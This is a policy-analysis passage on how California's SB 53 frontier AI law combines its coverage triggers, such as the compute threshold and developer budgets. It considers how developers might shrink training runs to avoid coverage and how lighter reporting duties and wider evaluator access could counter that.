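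How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. If a law covers only developers that meet every condition, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, a developer can escape by avoiding whichever condition is easiest to avoid, whereas it has to avoid them all if any one is enough. A law that covered companies with large research budgets, models above 10^25 FLOP and models with dangerous test results would leave few worthwhile ways to avoid coverage, but it would also cover many harmless models.

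Lighter duties at the first step would reduce that cost. Reporting only a model's compute and a few test scores at 10^25 FLOP might cost a developer $100,000. On the same assumptions as before, only runs of up to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would then be worth shrinking, compared with 2.4 × 10^25 when compliance costs $5 million. The regulator would also learn about models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, about which American states now have almost no information. This follows Heim and Koessler's advice that a crude measure should trigger only modest duties.

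In their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer and colleagues put more weight on what happens after a company is covered. They recommend that California strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They want government bodies to check what companies report instead of relying on it. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome: one writer now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

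Stronger evaluation would help prevent avoidance only if evaluators could also examine models below the threshold. An auditor that sees only covered models can't tell whether a developer has an equally capable one at 9 × 10^25 operations. California could solve much of this problem by requiring companies with large AI budgets to report the training compute of all their leading models, including those below 10^26, and letting evaluators choose which ones to test.
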